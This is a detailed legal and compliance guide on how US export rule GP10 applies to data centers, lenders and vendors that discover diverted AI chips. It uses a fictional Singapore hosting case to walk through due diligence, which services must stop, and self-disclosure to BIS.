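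A host can also check serial numbers, though BIS does not mention this check in the guidance. It can read them from the labels and, where the system allows, through the server's management software, then ask the manufacturer who bought the units. If the buyer was a company in Taiwan that is not named in the customer's papers, the customer has to explain how it got them. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a warranty replacement, and a smuggler can hide one by swapping labels.

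If the serial numbers match, the machines are probably the ones in the sales record, but the record may not name the real buyer. In the fictional case, all 128 serial numbers could match the exporter's invoice even if the email is true, because the alleged lie is about who was behind the purchase.

### The site's capacity to run the servers

BIS advises exporters to get a written attestation from the data center, separate from anything the buyer signs. The data center should confirm that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can run the type of server in the order. Without the attestation, a smuggler could name a real data center whose staff know nothing about the order. BIS also recommends visiting the site or using an independent certified auditor to confirm the answers.

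The capacity check compares the power the servers need with the power the data center can supply. An eight-H100 server can draw about 10.2 kilowatts, so the fictional customer's 128 servers need about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. If the data center had only 400 kilowatts to spare, it could run 39 of them at full power, and the exporter should ask where the other 89 were going. A host that lacks the power but signs the attestation to win the contract risks making a false statement in connection with an export.

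BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips, because they could give Chinese companies enough computing power to train AI models. Ten megawatts would run about 980 servers with eight H100 chips each, or roughly 7,800 chips. A provider can exceed the November 2026 computing threshold with 95 such servers, which draw less than one megawatt. The 10-megawatt test may help an exporter decide which sites to examine most closely, but a host below that level cannot treat the test as an exemption.

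### The intended workload

There is a separate red flag for IaaS providers because their customers can use the chips without receiving them. BIS suggests that exporters obtain an attestation that the provider is not giving access to advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The exporter should also ask the provider to comply with the EAR and pass the same obligations on to its customers.

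A provider with some lawful Chinese business may be unable to give the broadest of these assurances, and it should not sign one that is untrue. If it rents 200 H100s to a Chinese online retailer, for example, it can tell its supplier about the rental, give the total as about 3.2 million TPP, and explain what the retailer runs. The supplier then has a red flag, but it also has an explanation it can check.

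The provider should also ask its own customers, before they start, whether they will train models, run finished ones, operate a recommender system or resell the capacity, and for whom. A customer that wants the recommender exclusion should describe the system and the shopping or video service that uses it. If BIS licensed the chips for China under its January 2026 policy, the provider must also ask about users with ties to Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, according to Morrison Foerster.

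### Changes during the contract

A customer's answers can become outdated even if the servers don't move. A Chinese group might buy the customer, or the customer might stop its own research and start renting out the chips. A host can require customers to report a new parent, use or reseller within a fixed number of days. It should also repeat the ownership check at renewal and after warning signs such as an unfamiliar company paying the invoices or a request to move the servers. Morrison Foerster recommends that infrastructure companies use contracts with audit rights, grounds for suspension and termination, and a duty to cooperate with official end-use checks, like the one ALX failed in Singapore. In these checks, BIS examines whether goods are where they should be and with the right user.

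The host can get some of this information from its own access logs, which can record who used the machines, when and from where. Logins from Shenzhen are a reason to ask whether a Chinese company is using the chips, though they do not prove it, because an employee may be traveling.

### Resolving a red flag and keeping a record

An explanation resolves a red flag if it accounts for the fact that raised the flag and the host has a reasonable basis for believing it. Suppose a Hong Kong company pays the customer's bills. If the customer's director writes that the company is "a trusted partner", the host learns almost nothing. But if the customer provides a loan agreement, and public accounts show that the company finances equipment for many unrelated businesses, the payments have an ordinary explanation. The host should still check who owns the lender and whether the loan gives it control over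 the servers.

A license can also resolve the concern, even for a Chinese buyer. According to Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, the US approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But the host has to check that the license matches the model and location of the chips, since a license for H200s in Shenzhen does not cover H100s in Malaysia.

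BIS says that a customer's unwillingness to attest to requested information may itself be a red flag. If the customer refuses to answer, the host should hold off on accepting the servers or, if they are already running, treat the matter as a possible diversion.

The record should include the date the concern arose, the questions and answers, copies of the documents, who made the decision, and why. A note that says only "Ownership checked, no issues" will be of little use two years later. Part 762 of the EAR generally requires parties to keep records of covered transactions for five years. That is a sensible minimum even for a host that is unsure whether the duty applies to it. A careful record can help show that the host reached an honest conclusion, but it can also show that someone noticed a problem and did nothing.

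### Where the checks fail

Shell companies can pass a check that consists of collecting documents, because a local agent can provide an address, a website and a director within days. Nominee owners are harder to detect because they do hold the shares, but on behalf of someone else under a private agreement.

Tracing a customer's funding may reveal more than checking its share register. In the fictional case, the customer owns $32 million of servers and pays $12 million a year for hosting. If its accounts show capital of $100,000 and no revenue, the Singapore company should ask who financed the purchase and who would keep the servers if the customer defaulted. This check can still fail if the hidden purchaser routes the money through a respectable lender.

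A US-owned company may still be under foreign control. Kenyon describes a November 2026 CBS News report that Nvidia was still selling its most advanced chips to nominally US-owned companies controlled by Chinese entities. This matters for the five countries that the November rule added, because US-headquartered companies can receive chips there without a license. An American company under Chinese influence does not necessarily have a Chinese ultimate parent, so the host would need to examine what form the control takes.

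A data center that sells computing power to a reseller may know the reseller well but know nothing about its customers. The data center can require the reseller to name its customers, or at least the largest ones, and say where they are headquartered. It can also reserve the right to audit the list. However, the reseller may regard the list as a trade secret, and a reseller that is hiding a Chinese customer can leave that customer off.

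Contracts, privacy laws and encryption can prevent the host from inspecting a customer's workload or reading its data. The host can usually measure power use and network traffic, and steady heavy use of hundreds of connected chips suggests training. But training a chatbot can look much like training a recommender system from outside, and these measurements don't show who will get the finished model. A customer in Shenzhen can also connect through a computer in Singapore, which makes the login location misleading.

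Morrison Foerster advises that no single measure is sufficient in every case, and that a compliance program that lacks one measure may still be adequate. A host that cannot inspect workloads should therefore put more effort into ownership, payments and contract terms.

### What location verification can show

Chip location verification estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to reply to a message. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away.

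A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion can delay even a nearby chip's reply. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, because another machine with a copy of the key could answer in the chip's place.

Location data is most useful to an exporter or lender that has no one at the site. The Singapore company already knows where its customer's servers are because it runs them. The data would not show who bought them, whether the exporter had a license or who is logging in, and it would not reliably detect a transfer to another company in the same building. Old location records might help if they showed that the servers had been in China before they reached Malaysia.

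In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that customers could choose to install to monitor their chips, including the chips' location. A customer trying to conceal diversion can decline to install it. BIS did not recommend location verification in its May 2025 guidance.

As introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. It would also require companies with export authorization to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

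The House passed a new version of the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the bill would not help determine where a chip is.

### Whether looking harder creates liability

Some companies may worry that these checks will hurt them, because a host that investigates may gain the knowledge that triggers GP10. The Singapore company could lose $1 million a month by asking a question that a less careful competitor would skip.

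The worry is a poor reason to avoid ordinary checks, though it has some basis. BIS repeats its warning against self-blinding in the diversion guidance. Since November 2026, a data center that doesn't ask about ownership also has to explain why it skipped due diligence that BIS says it must perform. A host can't count on staying ignorant, because a supplier, a bank or a former employee of the customer may tell it.

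The worry is more reasonable for unusual searches that nothing has prompted. If a customer's ownership records are clear and there are no red flags, a host does not blind itself by declining to hire investigators to follow the customer's directors. The host should decide which checks to make for each kind of customer before it knows the results. Dropping the ownership check for one customer because the answer might be inconvenient would be much harder to defend.

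## Which services must stop

Suppose the Singapore company follows up on the email and learns that a Chinese company on the Entity List was behind the purchase and that nobody had a license. GP10 now forbids the Singapore company to do certain things with the 128 servers, but it does not forbid all business with the customer. If the customer keeps a lawfully exported storage system in another hall, GP10 does not stop the Singapore company from continuing to host it.

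The list of forbidden acts suits goods that people ship, store and repair. An AI cluster also depends on software vendors, network operators, lenders and insurers, some of whom never handle the chips. BIS does not appear to have published a definition of "otherwise service" that would clarify whether their work counts.

### Use, store and finance

In ordinary English, running a computer is using it. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. That definition is for controls on technology and may not govern GP10, but it includes operation, so it doesn't help a host that wants to keep the servers on. Several people can use a server at once. The customer uses it by training a model, and the host arguably uses it by operating it for the customer.

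BIS seems to consider a server running in a rack to be in storage, though a host might argue that "store" means putting goods away, as a warehouse does. BIS's May 2026 statement allowed data center operators to continue the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of certain chips, which would have been pointless if those words did not describe what data centers do. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that the "bona fide operators" covered by the statement could include several kinds of business in a data center.

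A bank finances the servers if it lends money to buy them, leases them out or takes them as security for a new loan. If the bank paid out a loan before it knew of the violation, extending the loan or advancing more money would be financing with knowledge. Leaving the debt outstanding may not be, although the wording does not exclude that reading. Buying shares in the customer is less directly connected to the servers, unless the customer is raising the money to pay for them.

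### How far "otherwise service" extends

The list of acts in BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* ends with the words "or otherwise service, in whole or in part, any item".

On a narrow reading, servicing a machine means maintaining or repairing it. This reading has some support in the standard denial order that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to cut a person off from US exports. One paragraph of that order defines servicing as "installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing". That definition covers a technician working on a server but not a bank.

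But the definition applies only to that paragraph, which suggests that the word can have a broader meaning elsewhere. Another paragraph of the same order forbids a denied person from "otherwise servicing in any way, any transaction involving any item", where servicing clearly includes commercial help with a deal. In GP10, too, "otherwise service" follows storing, financing and transporting, none of which is maintenance, so a court would probably take the phrase to mean other services of the same general kind as those.

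The comparison with the denial order also helps providers, because the order covers servicing a transaction, while GP10 covers servicing an item. Both texts come from the 1996 rewrite, so the drafters could have used the order's wider wording in GP10, although BIS has amended both texts since. BIS could reply that GP10's heading refers to "Proceeding with transactions", but a heading usually carries less weight than the rule beneath it.

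The most defensible reading is that GP10 covers a service if the provider directs it at the tainted item, for example by keeping the item running, altering it, or helping someone to hold, move or pay for it. Replacing a server's power supply would be covered, but running the customer's payroll would not, even though the customer could not operate the servers without paid staff. Covering every service that the servers need to keep running would be too broad, because the local water company would then count as servicing every server that its water helps to cool.

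The words "in whole or in part" mean that even a small contribution can breach GP10. An engineer who replaces one fan in one server can breach it, as can a bank that supplies a tenth of a loan. But the phrase concerns only how much of the servicing a person does, so it doesn't make payroll work a service to the server.

### The Russian aircraft notices

BIS has applied the phrase most publicly to aircraft. On February 24, 2022, it began requiring licenses for many aircraft bound for Russia. A week later, it withdrew a license exception for aircraft that Russians owned, controlled, chartered or leased (International Trade Insights, *BIS Signals Aggressive Enforcement Approach to Russia-Related EAR Violations*, 2022). A Russian airline could then violate the EAR by flying its own Boeing from Istanbul back to Russia.

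On March 18, BIS's *Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022) listed aircraft that appeared to have made such flights. According to the law firm Katten, there were nearly 100, all Boeings except one Gulfstream, and most were apparently leased to Russian airlines. BIS warned that anyone, anywhere, who provided "any form of service" to these aircraft without authorization risked violating the EAR. Its examples were refueling, maintenance, repair, and providing spare parts or services.

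Refueling is the most important example for a data center. Fueling an aircraft does not repair or alter it, so BIS was not using the narrow definition from its denial orders. A host that supplies electricity to a rack of servers does something similar, since the servers need constant power to work.

All of BIS's examples, though, involve work on a particular aircraft or supplies for it. BIS did not say whether an airport that lets the aircraft land, or a caterer that delivers meals to it, is servicing it. Taken literally, "any form of service" includes both. The notice is also a press release, in which BIS wrote that servicing the aircraft "may constitute a violation", and a court would not have to accept the agency's view. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous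 and the reading reflects the agency's considered, official position.

The notice quickly led several companies to disclose possible violations and ask BIS for permission to deal with the aircraft. BIS allowed 12 of them to leave Russia so that the Russian government could not keep control of them. BIS's *Commerce Department Updates List Of Aircraft Exported To Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022), dated March 30, removed those 12 from the list and added 73 others. In a note to other governments, which Bulgaria's aviation authority posted online, the U.S. government (2022) thanked its partners for ensuring that companies in their countries did not supply fuel or maintenance to the listed aircraft.

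Katten explained that after the violation, nobody could sell, transfer or export the aircraft, among other things. A leasing company that had done nothing wrong could therefore need permission to recover its own property. Lenders with AI servers as collateral could face the same problem. If a bank had lent the customer in the fictional case $20 million against the servers, and the customer defaulted after the bank learned of the diversion, the bank could not safely seize and sell them without permission from BIS.

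### Illegally exported equipment in Libya

Most of the US embargo on Libya ended on April 29, 2004, but GP10 continued to apply to equipment sent there illegally during the embargo. Suppose someone shipped an American pump to Libya without a license in 1998. In late 2004, an engineer who knew this could not lawfully repair the pump, even if exporting a new one no longer required a license.

BIS dealt with this in March 2005 by adding section 764.7 to the EAR. The section covers what BIS calls "installed base" items and sets rules according to their sensitivity. People no longer need a license to use or service less sensitive items, such as those not on the Commerce Control List, or to deal with them in the other ways that section 764.2(e) forbids. However, within 90 days of first doing so, they must report to BIS all the material facts they know about how the item reached Libya.

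More sensitive equipment still requires a license. BIS decides case by case, favoring civil uses and generally refusing applications that involve the military, police or intelligence services. Anyone who took part in the original illegal export cannot use either procedure and should disclose the violation to BIS instead.

The Libya rule is good evidence that BIS thinks GP10 applies to people who took no part in the violation, and that it still applies after the violated restriction has been lifted. If GP10 bound only the original exporter, other people would not have needed special permission to repair the equipment. BIS has created no similar exemption for AI chips. Even if it copied the Libya rule, servicing diverted H100s would still require a license, because the exemption excludes items controlled for regional stability, as H100s are.

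The section is also relevant to companies that supply parts but never touch the machine. Its licensing procedure applies to a person who knows that an item going to a third party "will be used on" the more sensitive installed equipment. This gives some support to BIS officials' informal position on companies that export components for Ascend servers, which Lichtenbaum doubted. But it could also count against that position, because BIS expressly extended the Libya rule to parts and might not have needed to if GP10 already covered them.

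### What BIS expects of banks

BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions*, published on October 9, 2024, explains how GP10 applies to banks. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* describes the guidance as apparently the first formal indication that BIS could take action against banks for directly violating the export rules. Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* notes that the guidance implied a significant expansion of banks' obligations, although BIS had adopted no new regulation.

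BIS recommends that banks check new customers, and recheck them regularly, against its lists of restricted parties and against lists of companies that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia. If a listed customer trades in goods subject to the EAR, the bank should ask it to certify that it has adequate export controls. BIS also states that being on one of its lists does not by itself prevent a company from receiving banking services. This is consistent with reading GP10 as restricting dealings in particular items rather than all dealings with their owner.

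For most individual payments, BIS expects checks only afterwards, because it accepts that a bank will usually know too little to judge each transaction in advance. The bank should look for red flags among the payments it has already processed. BIS considers four signs serious enough to indicate a high probability of evasion:

- The customer refuses to give details of end users, end uses or ownership.
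- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list.
- A party shares premises with a company on the Entity List or the Treasury Department's sanctions list, or uses an address that BIS considers a high diversion risk.
- Someone changes the payment route at the last minute so that the money no longer comes from a country of concern.

If the bank can't resolve one of these red flags, BIS recommends that it refuse future transactions with the parties. Otherwise it risks breaching GP10. The earlier payment is less of a problem, because the bank did not have knowledge at the time.

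BIS recommends checks before payment only when money crosses a border or when a transaction has some other probable link to an export, reexport or in-country transfer. In those cases, the bank needs to compare the parties only with the Denied Persons List, named military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries, and certain high-risk companies on the Entity List, including those with a footnote 4 designation. The bank should check the names it learns in the ordinary course of business, such as the sender and recipient in an interbank message, and need not ask for more. If a name matches, BIS advises the bank to hold the payment until it can establish that the underlying shipment is authorized or not subject to the EAR.

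A bank can also learn of a violation from BIS. Banks report suspicious activity to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and BIS may respond to a report by giving the bank information that establishes knowledge of the violation. BIS then expects the bank to stop financing or servicing the goods, and to close the customer's account if necessary to do so.

In the fictional case, the customer sends $1 million a month from Malaysia to Singapore. If the bank screened the payment in advance, it would probably find nothing, because the hidden purchaser's name does not appear in the payment message. If the Singapore company told its bank what it had learned, the bank would have knowledge before the next payment. The bank could argue that the money pays for hosting and not for the servers. BIS's guidance mostly covers payments for shipments and doesn't address this argument,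 but a payment that keeps diverted servers running is close enough to "otherwise service" that a cautious bank would hold it.

### Applying the rule to AI computing

The table assumes that the provider knows of the violation and that BIS has not given it permission to continue.

| Service | Does GP10 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running the servers | Clearly covered | Operating them is use, and looking after them is servicing |
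| Renting them out | Clearly covered | The owner puts the servers to commercial use and may also be lending them |
| Colocation, including power to the racks | Clearly covered | The host stores the servers, and powering them resembles refueling an aircraft |
| Electricity for the whole building | Probably outside | The utility supplies the site, not particular servers |
| Repair and warranty replacement | Clearly covered | This is servicing even on the narrow reading |
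| Firmware and driver updates for identified servers | Clearly covered | The supplier maintains or modifies those servers |
| Drivers on a public website | Probably outside | The supplier does not direct them at a known diverted server |
| Cluster software | Arguable | It helps the servers work, but the vendor may have no contact with them |
| Network links between the servers | Arguable | They make the cluster useful, but the operator may work only on its own equipment |
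| Ordinary internet connection | Probably outside | It is a general service to the customer or the site |
| Loan to buy the servers, or secured on them | Clearly covered | Financing is a named act |
| Insurance on the servers | Arguable | It protects the owner's investment, but GP10 does not name it |
| Selling computing time bought from someone else | Arguable | The reseller sells time, not servers, but may be using the servers |

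A colocation company rents out space, power and cooling for machines that belong to someone else. It stores the servers and keeps them powered, even if it can argue that it doesn't "use" them because it never logs in. A landlord that leases a whole building to a data center operator, and has no access to the equipment, has a better argument that the operator is the one storing it.

Cluster software divides work among servers and restarts jobs after a failure. If the vendor's engineers install it on the diverted servers and adjust it for them, the vendor is probably servicing those servers. If the customer bought a standard license two years ago and runs the software without help, the vendor has a much stronger argument that it is not servicing them. Continuing technical support falls between these cases, and a vendor that knows it is supporting diverted servers would be safer to stop.

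Suppose the host uses one system to assign jobs to both the 128 diverted servers and 100 clean ones. It can keep using the system for the clean servers, but it has to remove the diverted servers from the pool, or the system will keep sending them work.

The status of a network link under the prohibition depends partly on where the link is. The fast connections that let the servers train a model together are almost part of the computer. A contractor that configures the network cards inside the diverted servers is working on the item itself, while a telecom company that brings a fiber line to the building is not working on the item and may be carrying traffic for every other customer there.

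Insurers can point out that GP10 lists financing but not insurance, and that Congress has named insurance when it wanted to restrict it. The Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012, for example, provided for sanctions on people who insured Iran's national oil and tanker companies. BIS could answer that insuring servers is a commercial service of the same kind as financing them, especially if the bank will not lend without a policy. The insurers' argument seems slightly stronger on the text, but the phrase "any form of service" in BIS's aircraft notice supports the broader reading.

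Suppose a Jakarta company buys blocks of time on the diverted servers and resells them to start-ups. GP10 forbids selling an "item", but the reseller could rely on BIS's position since 2009 that computing capacity is a service. GP10 also forbids "use", which would be harder for the reseller to get around, because a person who sends jobs to a chip is using it, even from another country. The reseller might avoid this if the start-ups send the jobs themselves and it only handles the billing. If the time comes from a large pool and the reseller cannot tell which servers do the work, it may also lack knowledge about any particular item. Regardless of GP10, a company that supplies computing power to large Chinese customers may need a license under section 744.24.

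### What chip makers say about support

Nvidia has said publicly that it will not support diverted products. In July 2025, after the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of its chips had entered China illegally, Nvidia said it provides service and support "only to authorized NVIDIA products" (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition*, 2025). It has since told Tom's Hardware that diverted products would get "no service, support, or updates" (*Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*). It took the same position in response to a US criminal case over the alleged smuggling of Supermicro servers (Wccftech, *SuperMicro Allegedly Smuggled $2.5B in NVIDIA Chips to China With Fake Servers*). Other chip makers do not appear to have made comparable public statements.

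Nvidia's position is consistent with GP10, but it is a commercial policy and gives little indication of what the law prohibits. The word "authorized" could also exclude chips that someone bought outside Nvidia's approved sales channels without breaking any export rule.

Without repairs, a cluster would gradually shrink. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips interrupted the training 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, the 1,024 chips in the fictional case would have about 60 faults a year. Refusing updates is harder to enforce, because Nvidia offers many of its drivers for public download and a customer with diverted servers can install them without asking for help.

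### Keeping or discarding the hardware

GP10's list of prohibited acts includes storing, transferring, forwarding, removing and disposing of diverted items, so a provider that learns of a diversion can still violate it after switching the servers off. Leaving them in the racks is storing them. If the Singapore company returns them to the customer, it may be transferring or forwarding them. If it moves them to a locked room, it is removing and then storing them. Scrapping them is disposing of them.

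Even an orderly shutdown can be a problem, because the customer will probably want to copy its data and trained models first, which means running the servers for a few more hours or days. If the data is on a separate storage system that nobody exported unlawfully, the host can return it without touching the diverted servers. Otherwise, the copying is a further use of unlawfully exported equipment.

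According to International Trade Insights, a company in this position must choose between violating the EAR further and disclosing the matter to BIS. Disclosure does not lift the prohibition, so the company also has to ask for permission to continue any of the listed acts. BIS told banks in 2024 that it does not generally authorize transactions that GP10 would otherwise prohibit. The EAR make one exception, for returning a disclosed item to the United States, which requires only a notice to BIS. The Singapore company does not own the servers, so it may be unable to return them without the customer's agreement.

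A host that switches the servers off and waits for BIS's answer has a reasonable defense. It could argue that "store" means keeping goods for a customer or for later use, not holding them untouched while asking BIS what to do, and that a rule should not be read to make every possible response unlawful. Past practice also supports the host. Lichtenbaum says companies typically left the goods alone until BIS gave permission, and he does not suggest that BIS treated the waiting as a new offense. But GP10 contains no exception for temporary storage, and BIS could say that the procedure for requesting permission is the only way to avoid a violation.

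Switching the servers off and leaving them in place is still less risky than the alternatives. It ends the customer's use of the chips and allows BIS to inspect the servers and decide where they should go. Returning them to the customer could let the hidden purchaser use them again. Scrapping them would destroy evidence, and BIS might then accuse the host of concealing the servers as well as disposing of them.

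## What a provider does after discovering a diversion

Suppose the June 3 email to the Singapore company comes from the customer's former finance director, who attached the purchase contract and the false end-user certificate. The company probably has knowledge of the violation that day, so it has to act before it knows all the facts.

### The first days

The company should suspend the affected services first, because each further hour of hosting may be a violation. It should end the running jobs, close remote access and shut down the 128 servers. It should also cancel any scheduled repairs, updates or shipments, and tell building security not to let anyone remove the servers.

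A provider that discovers a diversion should preserve its records the same day. Many systems delete access logs after a few weeks, so the provider has to turn off automatic deletion, including for email and chat. It should keep the original email with its attachments, the hosting contract, payment records, support requests and visitor logs. The Bureau of Industry and Security says a party that discloses a violation must keep every relevant document it has not handed over, until the bureau asks for it or makes a final decision.

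Engineers should then identify the affected hardware by serial number. They can read the labels and saved management records without switching anything on, and they should note where each server is. If the purchase contract covers only 120 of the 128 servers, the company needs to find out where the other eight came from, because GP10 may not apply to them.

The investigation should establish how the servers reached Malaysia, who has used them, and what the company's staff knew and when. Someone outside the sales team that signed the customer should lead it, preferably a lawyer who knows the EAR. If an account manager had worked out in April that the servers had been diverted, the company may have been violating GP10 for two months before the email arrived.

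### Disclosing a violation to BIS

Section 764.5 of the EAR explains how a party reports its own possible violations to the Office of Export Enforcement, the part of BIS that investigates and brings cases. BIS calls this a voluntary self-disclosure.

BIS handles voluntary self-disclosures on two tracks. For minor or technical violations, such as an immaterial filing error, a company can send a short report, and BIS generally closes the matter within 60 days. Significant violations, meaning those with an aggravating factor, follow a slower track. Awareness of the conduct is one such factor (Sandberg-Zakian, Shah and Carlson, 2024, *Exporters Should Approach Self-Disclosure With Caution*). Because a GP10 violation requires knowledge, a provider should expect the slower track.

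That track begins with an initial notice, which the company should send as soon as possible after discovering the violation. The notice can be a short email that names the company and a contact person and describes the suspected violations in general terms. If there is still a chance to keep the goods from an unauthorized user, the company should call instead and confirm in writing later.

The full account is due within 180 days after the office receives the notice. If the company meets that deadline, BIS treats everything in the account as disclosed on the date of the notice, including violations the company discovered afterwards. Suppose the Singapore company sends its notice on June 5 and learns in August that an account manager saw the hidden purchaser's name on a support request in April. The company can include this in the full account and still get credit for disclosing it on June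 5.

The date matters because a disclosure earns credit only if it arrives before a US agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry. The former finance director may also have written to BIS, or the exporter may have discovered the false certificate and reported it. A company that waits to disclose until it has finished investigating could therefore lose the credit.

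The company's senior management must also know about the disclosure and authorize it. If an engineer reports a violation to BIS on their own, the report does not count as a self-disclosure by the company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends that the review cover the five years before the notice. The Singapore company has hosted this customer for only six months, so most of its review would concern other customers, such as any that the same broker introduced. The full account should explain what kind of violation occurred and when and how it happened. It should identify everyone involved, with addresses, list the quantity, value and classification of the items and any license numbers, and describe any mitigating circumstances. The company must attach supporting documents and have a suitable official certify that the account is true to the best of the company's knowledge. A false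 statement in the account would be a separate violation.

A company that needs more than 180 days must ask for an extension before the deadline, because BIS will not consider a late request. The head of the enforcement office may attach conditions, such as requiring the company to agree to pause the time limit for bringing a case against it. A company that misses the deadline can lose some or all of the credit, but missing it is not a violation.

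After receiving the full account, BIS may take no action, send a warning letter, bring charges or refer the case to the Justice Department.

### Asking permission to continue

Under section 764.5(g), a person can ask BIS for permission to do things that GP10 and the parallel section 764.2(e) would otherwise forbid. Lawyers often call this a GP10 waiver. BIS's Office of Exporter Services decides on the request after consulting the enforcement office.

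Until September 2024, only parties that had disclosed their own violations could use this procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) opened it to any person who notifies the enforcement office that a violation has occurred. This mattered for hosts because a host that stopped work as soon as it knew of the diversion may have no violation to disclose. A bank that has lent against the servers, or an innocent business that uses them, can also apply.

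The 2024 amendments mostly codified policies that BIS had announced in memoranda since 2022. They created the two disclosure tracks and specified what a permission request must contain. They also changed how BIS calculates penalties and made it an aggravating factor when a company deliberately decides not to disclose its own significant violation.

Returning an unlawfully exported item to the United States now requires only a notice to the head of the enforcement office. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Wants More Self-Disclosures of Export Violations* reports that in January 2024, BIS offered only a presumption that it would recommend approving such returns. Once the item is back, no one needs further permission under section 764.5(g) to deal with it, as long as they follow the ordinary export rules. For a lender with $32 million of servers as collateral, returning them may be the most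 practical way to get something it can sell.

For anything else, the applicant sends a signed request on letterhead and attaches its disclosure or notification. The request must include the nature of the violation, the description, quantity, value and ECCN of the items, and the names and addresses of everyone it is meant to cover. The applicant must also state which of the forbidden activities it wants to carry out. The Bureau of Industry and Security stresses on its website that applicants should be very specific about these activities.

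A request to "continue servicing the customer" would therefore be poor. The Singapore company could instead ask to store the 128 servers, switched off, in a locked hall until BIS decides what should happen to them. It could separately ask to run eight of them for 48 hours to copy out other people's data. The company should name the landlord and any contractor who will handle the machines, since a permission that covers only the company may not protect them.

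If BIS grants the request, the activities it covers are no longer violations. The permission does not excuse anything the applicant did earlier, and the applicant still needs any license required to reexport the servers or transfer them within a country. If BIS let the Singapore company sell the servers, for example, the company would still need any license required for a buyer in Indonesia. A provider with large rentals to Chinese companies also still needs the separate license that section 744.24 requires, and must meet the February 17, 2027, deadline that BIS set for existing services.

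### How long BIS takes to answer

Section 764.5(g) sets no deadline for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to answer a permission request, and BIS does not appear to publish figures on how long it takes. By contrast, BIS generally has 90 days to resolve a license application or refer it to the President, not counting some delays, such as those the applicant has agreed to.

The best public evidence that BIS can answer quickly comes from the Russian aircraft cases, in which it allowed 12 aircraft to leave Russia within 12 days of publishing its list. But the US government wanted those aircraft out of Russia, and it may be less eager to help a data center resume business.

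In January 2024, Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, announced changes "to help expedite these requests", according to WTTL's *Axelrod Announces Self-Disclosure Updates*. He gave no target time, and said in the same speech that he had about 150 enforcement agents nationwide. Since BIS does not generally authorize what GP10 prohibits, a provider would be sensible to plan for months without an answer and for a possible refusal.

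### Whether to disclose

The EAR generally do not require anyone to report another party's violation. Under section 764.4, a person who learns of one "may notify" BIS. Staying silent about a violation is an aggravating factor only if the violation is significant and the company itself committed it.

One exception that a host could easily miss is that anyone who has made a statement or certification covered by the EAR must notify BIS in writing immediately on receiving information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that a material fact has changed. If the Singapore company signed an attestation for the exporter that named its customer as the end user, it probably has to correct that statement after receiving the email. The host could argue that nothing has "changed", because the statement was wrong from the start, but this would be an unattractive argument to make to BIS.

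If there was no attestation and the company shut the servers down within an hour of reading the email, it could lawfully say nothing to BIS. But it would still have 128 servers that it could not safely return, sell or scrap without permission, and to get permission it would have to tell BIS about the violation. Silence is therefore rarely practical for a company that holds the hardware. It is more realistic for a software vendor that can end its support and have nothing left to dispose of.

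Disclosure has risks too. Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues warn that an early permission request can contain mistakes or commit a company to concessions before it has established the facts. The enforcement officials who help review the request may later decide whether to charge the applicant. Disclosing a mere suspicion also makes it harder for a company to keep working on the servers, because under section 764.5(g) anyone who has made a self-disclosure "knows that a violation may have occurred". The company should be ready to stop that work when it files.

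A host that believes it has done nothing wrong can notify the enforcement office of the customer's violation without filing a self-disclosure. This avoids implying that the host broke the rules, and the 180-day deadline in section 764.5 does not apply to a person who only notifies. But if the host later finds that its account manager knew in April, it may have lost the chance to get credit for disclosing that. The Singapore company would do better to file a self-disclosure that covers any violations of its own without conceding that there were any.

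Reporting the customer can also help the company later. Axelrod said that if a company's tip leads to enforcement action, BIS will count it as "exceptional cooperation" in any future case against that company, even one about unrelated conduct.

### Disclosure to the Justice Department

Violating the EAR is a crime only if the violation is willful. A host that shut down the servers on the day it learned of the diversion probably has no crime to disclose. The Singapore company should consider going to the Justice Department if its investigation suggests that someone kept the servers running after realizing this was illegal.

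Telling BIS is generally not enough to earn credit from prosecutors. According to *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity*, the Justice Department's policy requires a company to disclose to one of the department's criminal components before there is an imminent threat of exposure or investigation. The company must also have had no existing duty to tell the department. A company that thinks it may need credit from both agencies should write to them at the same time.

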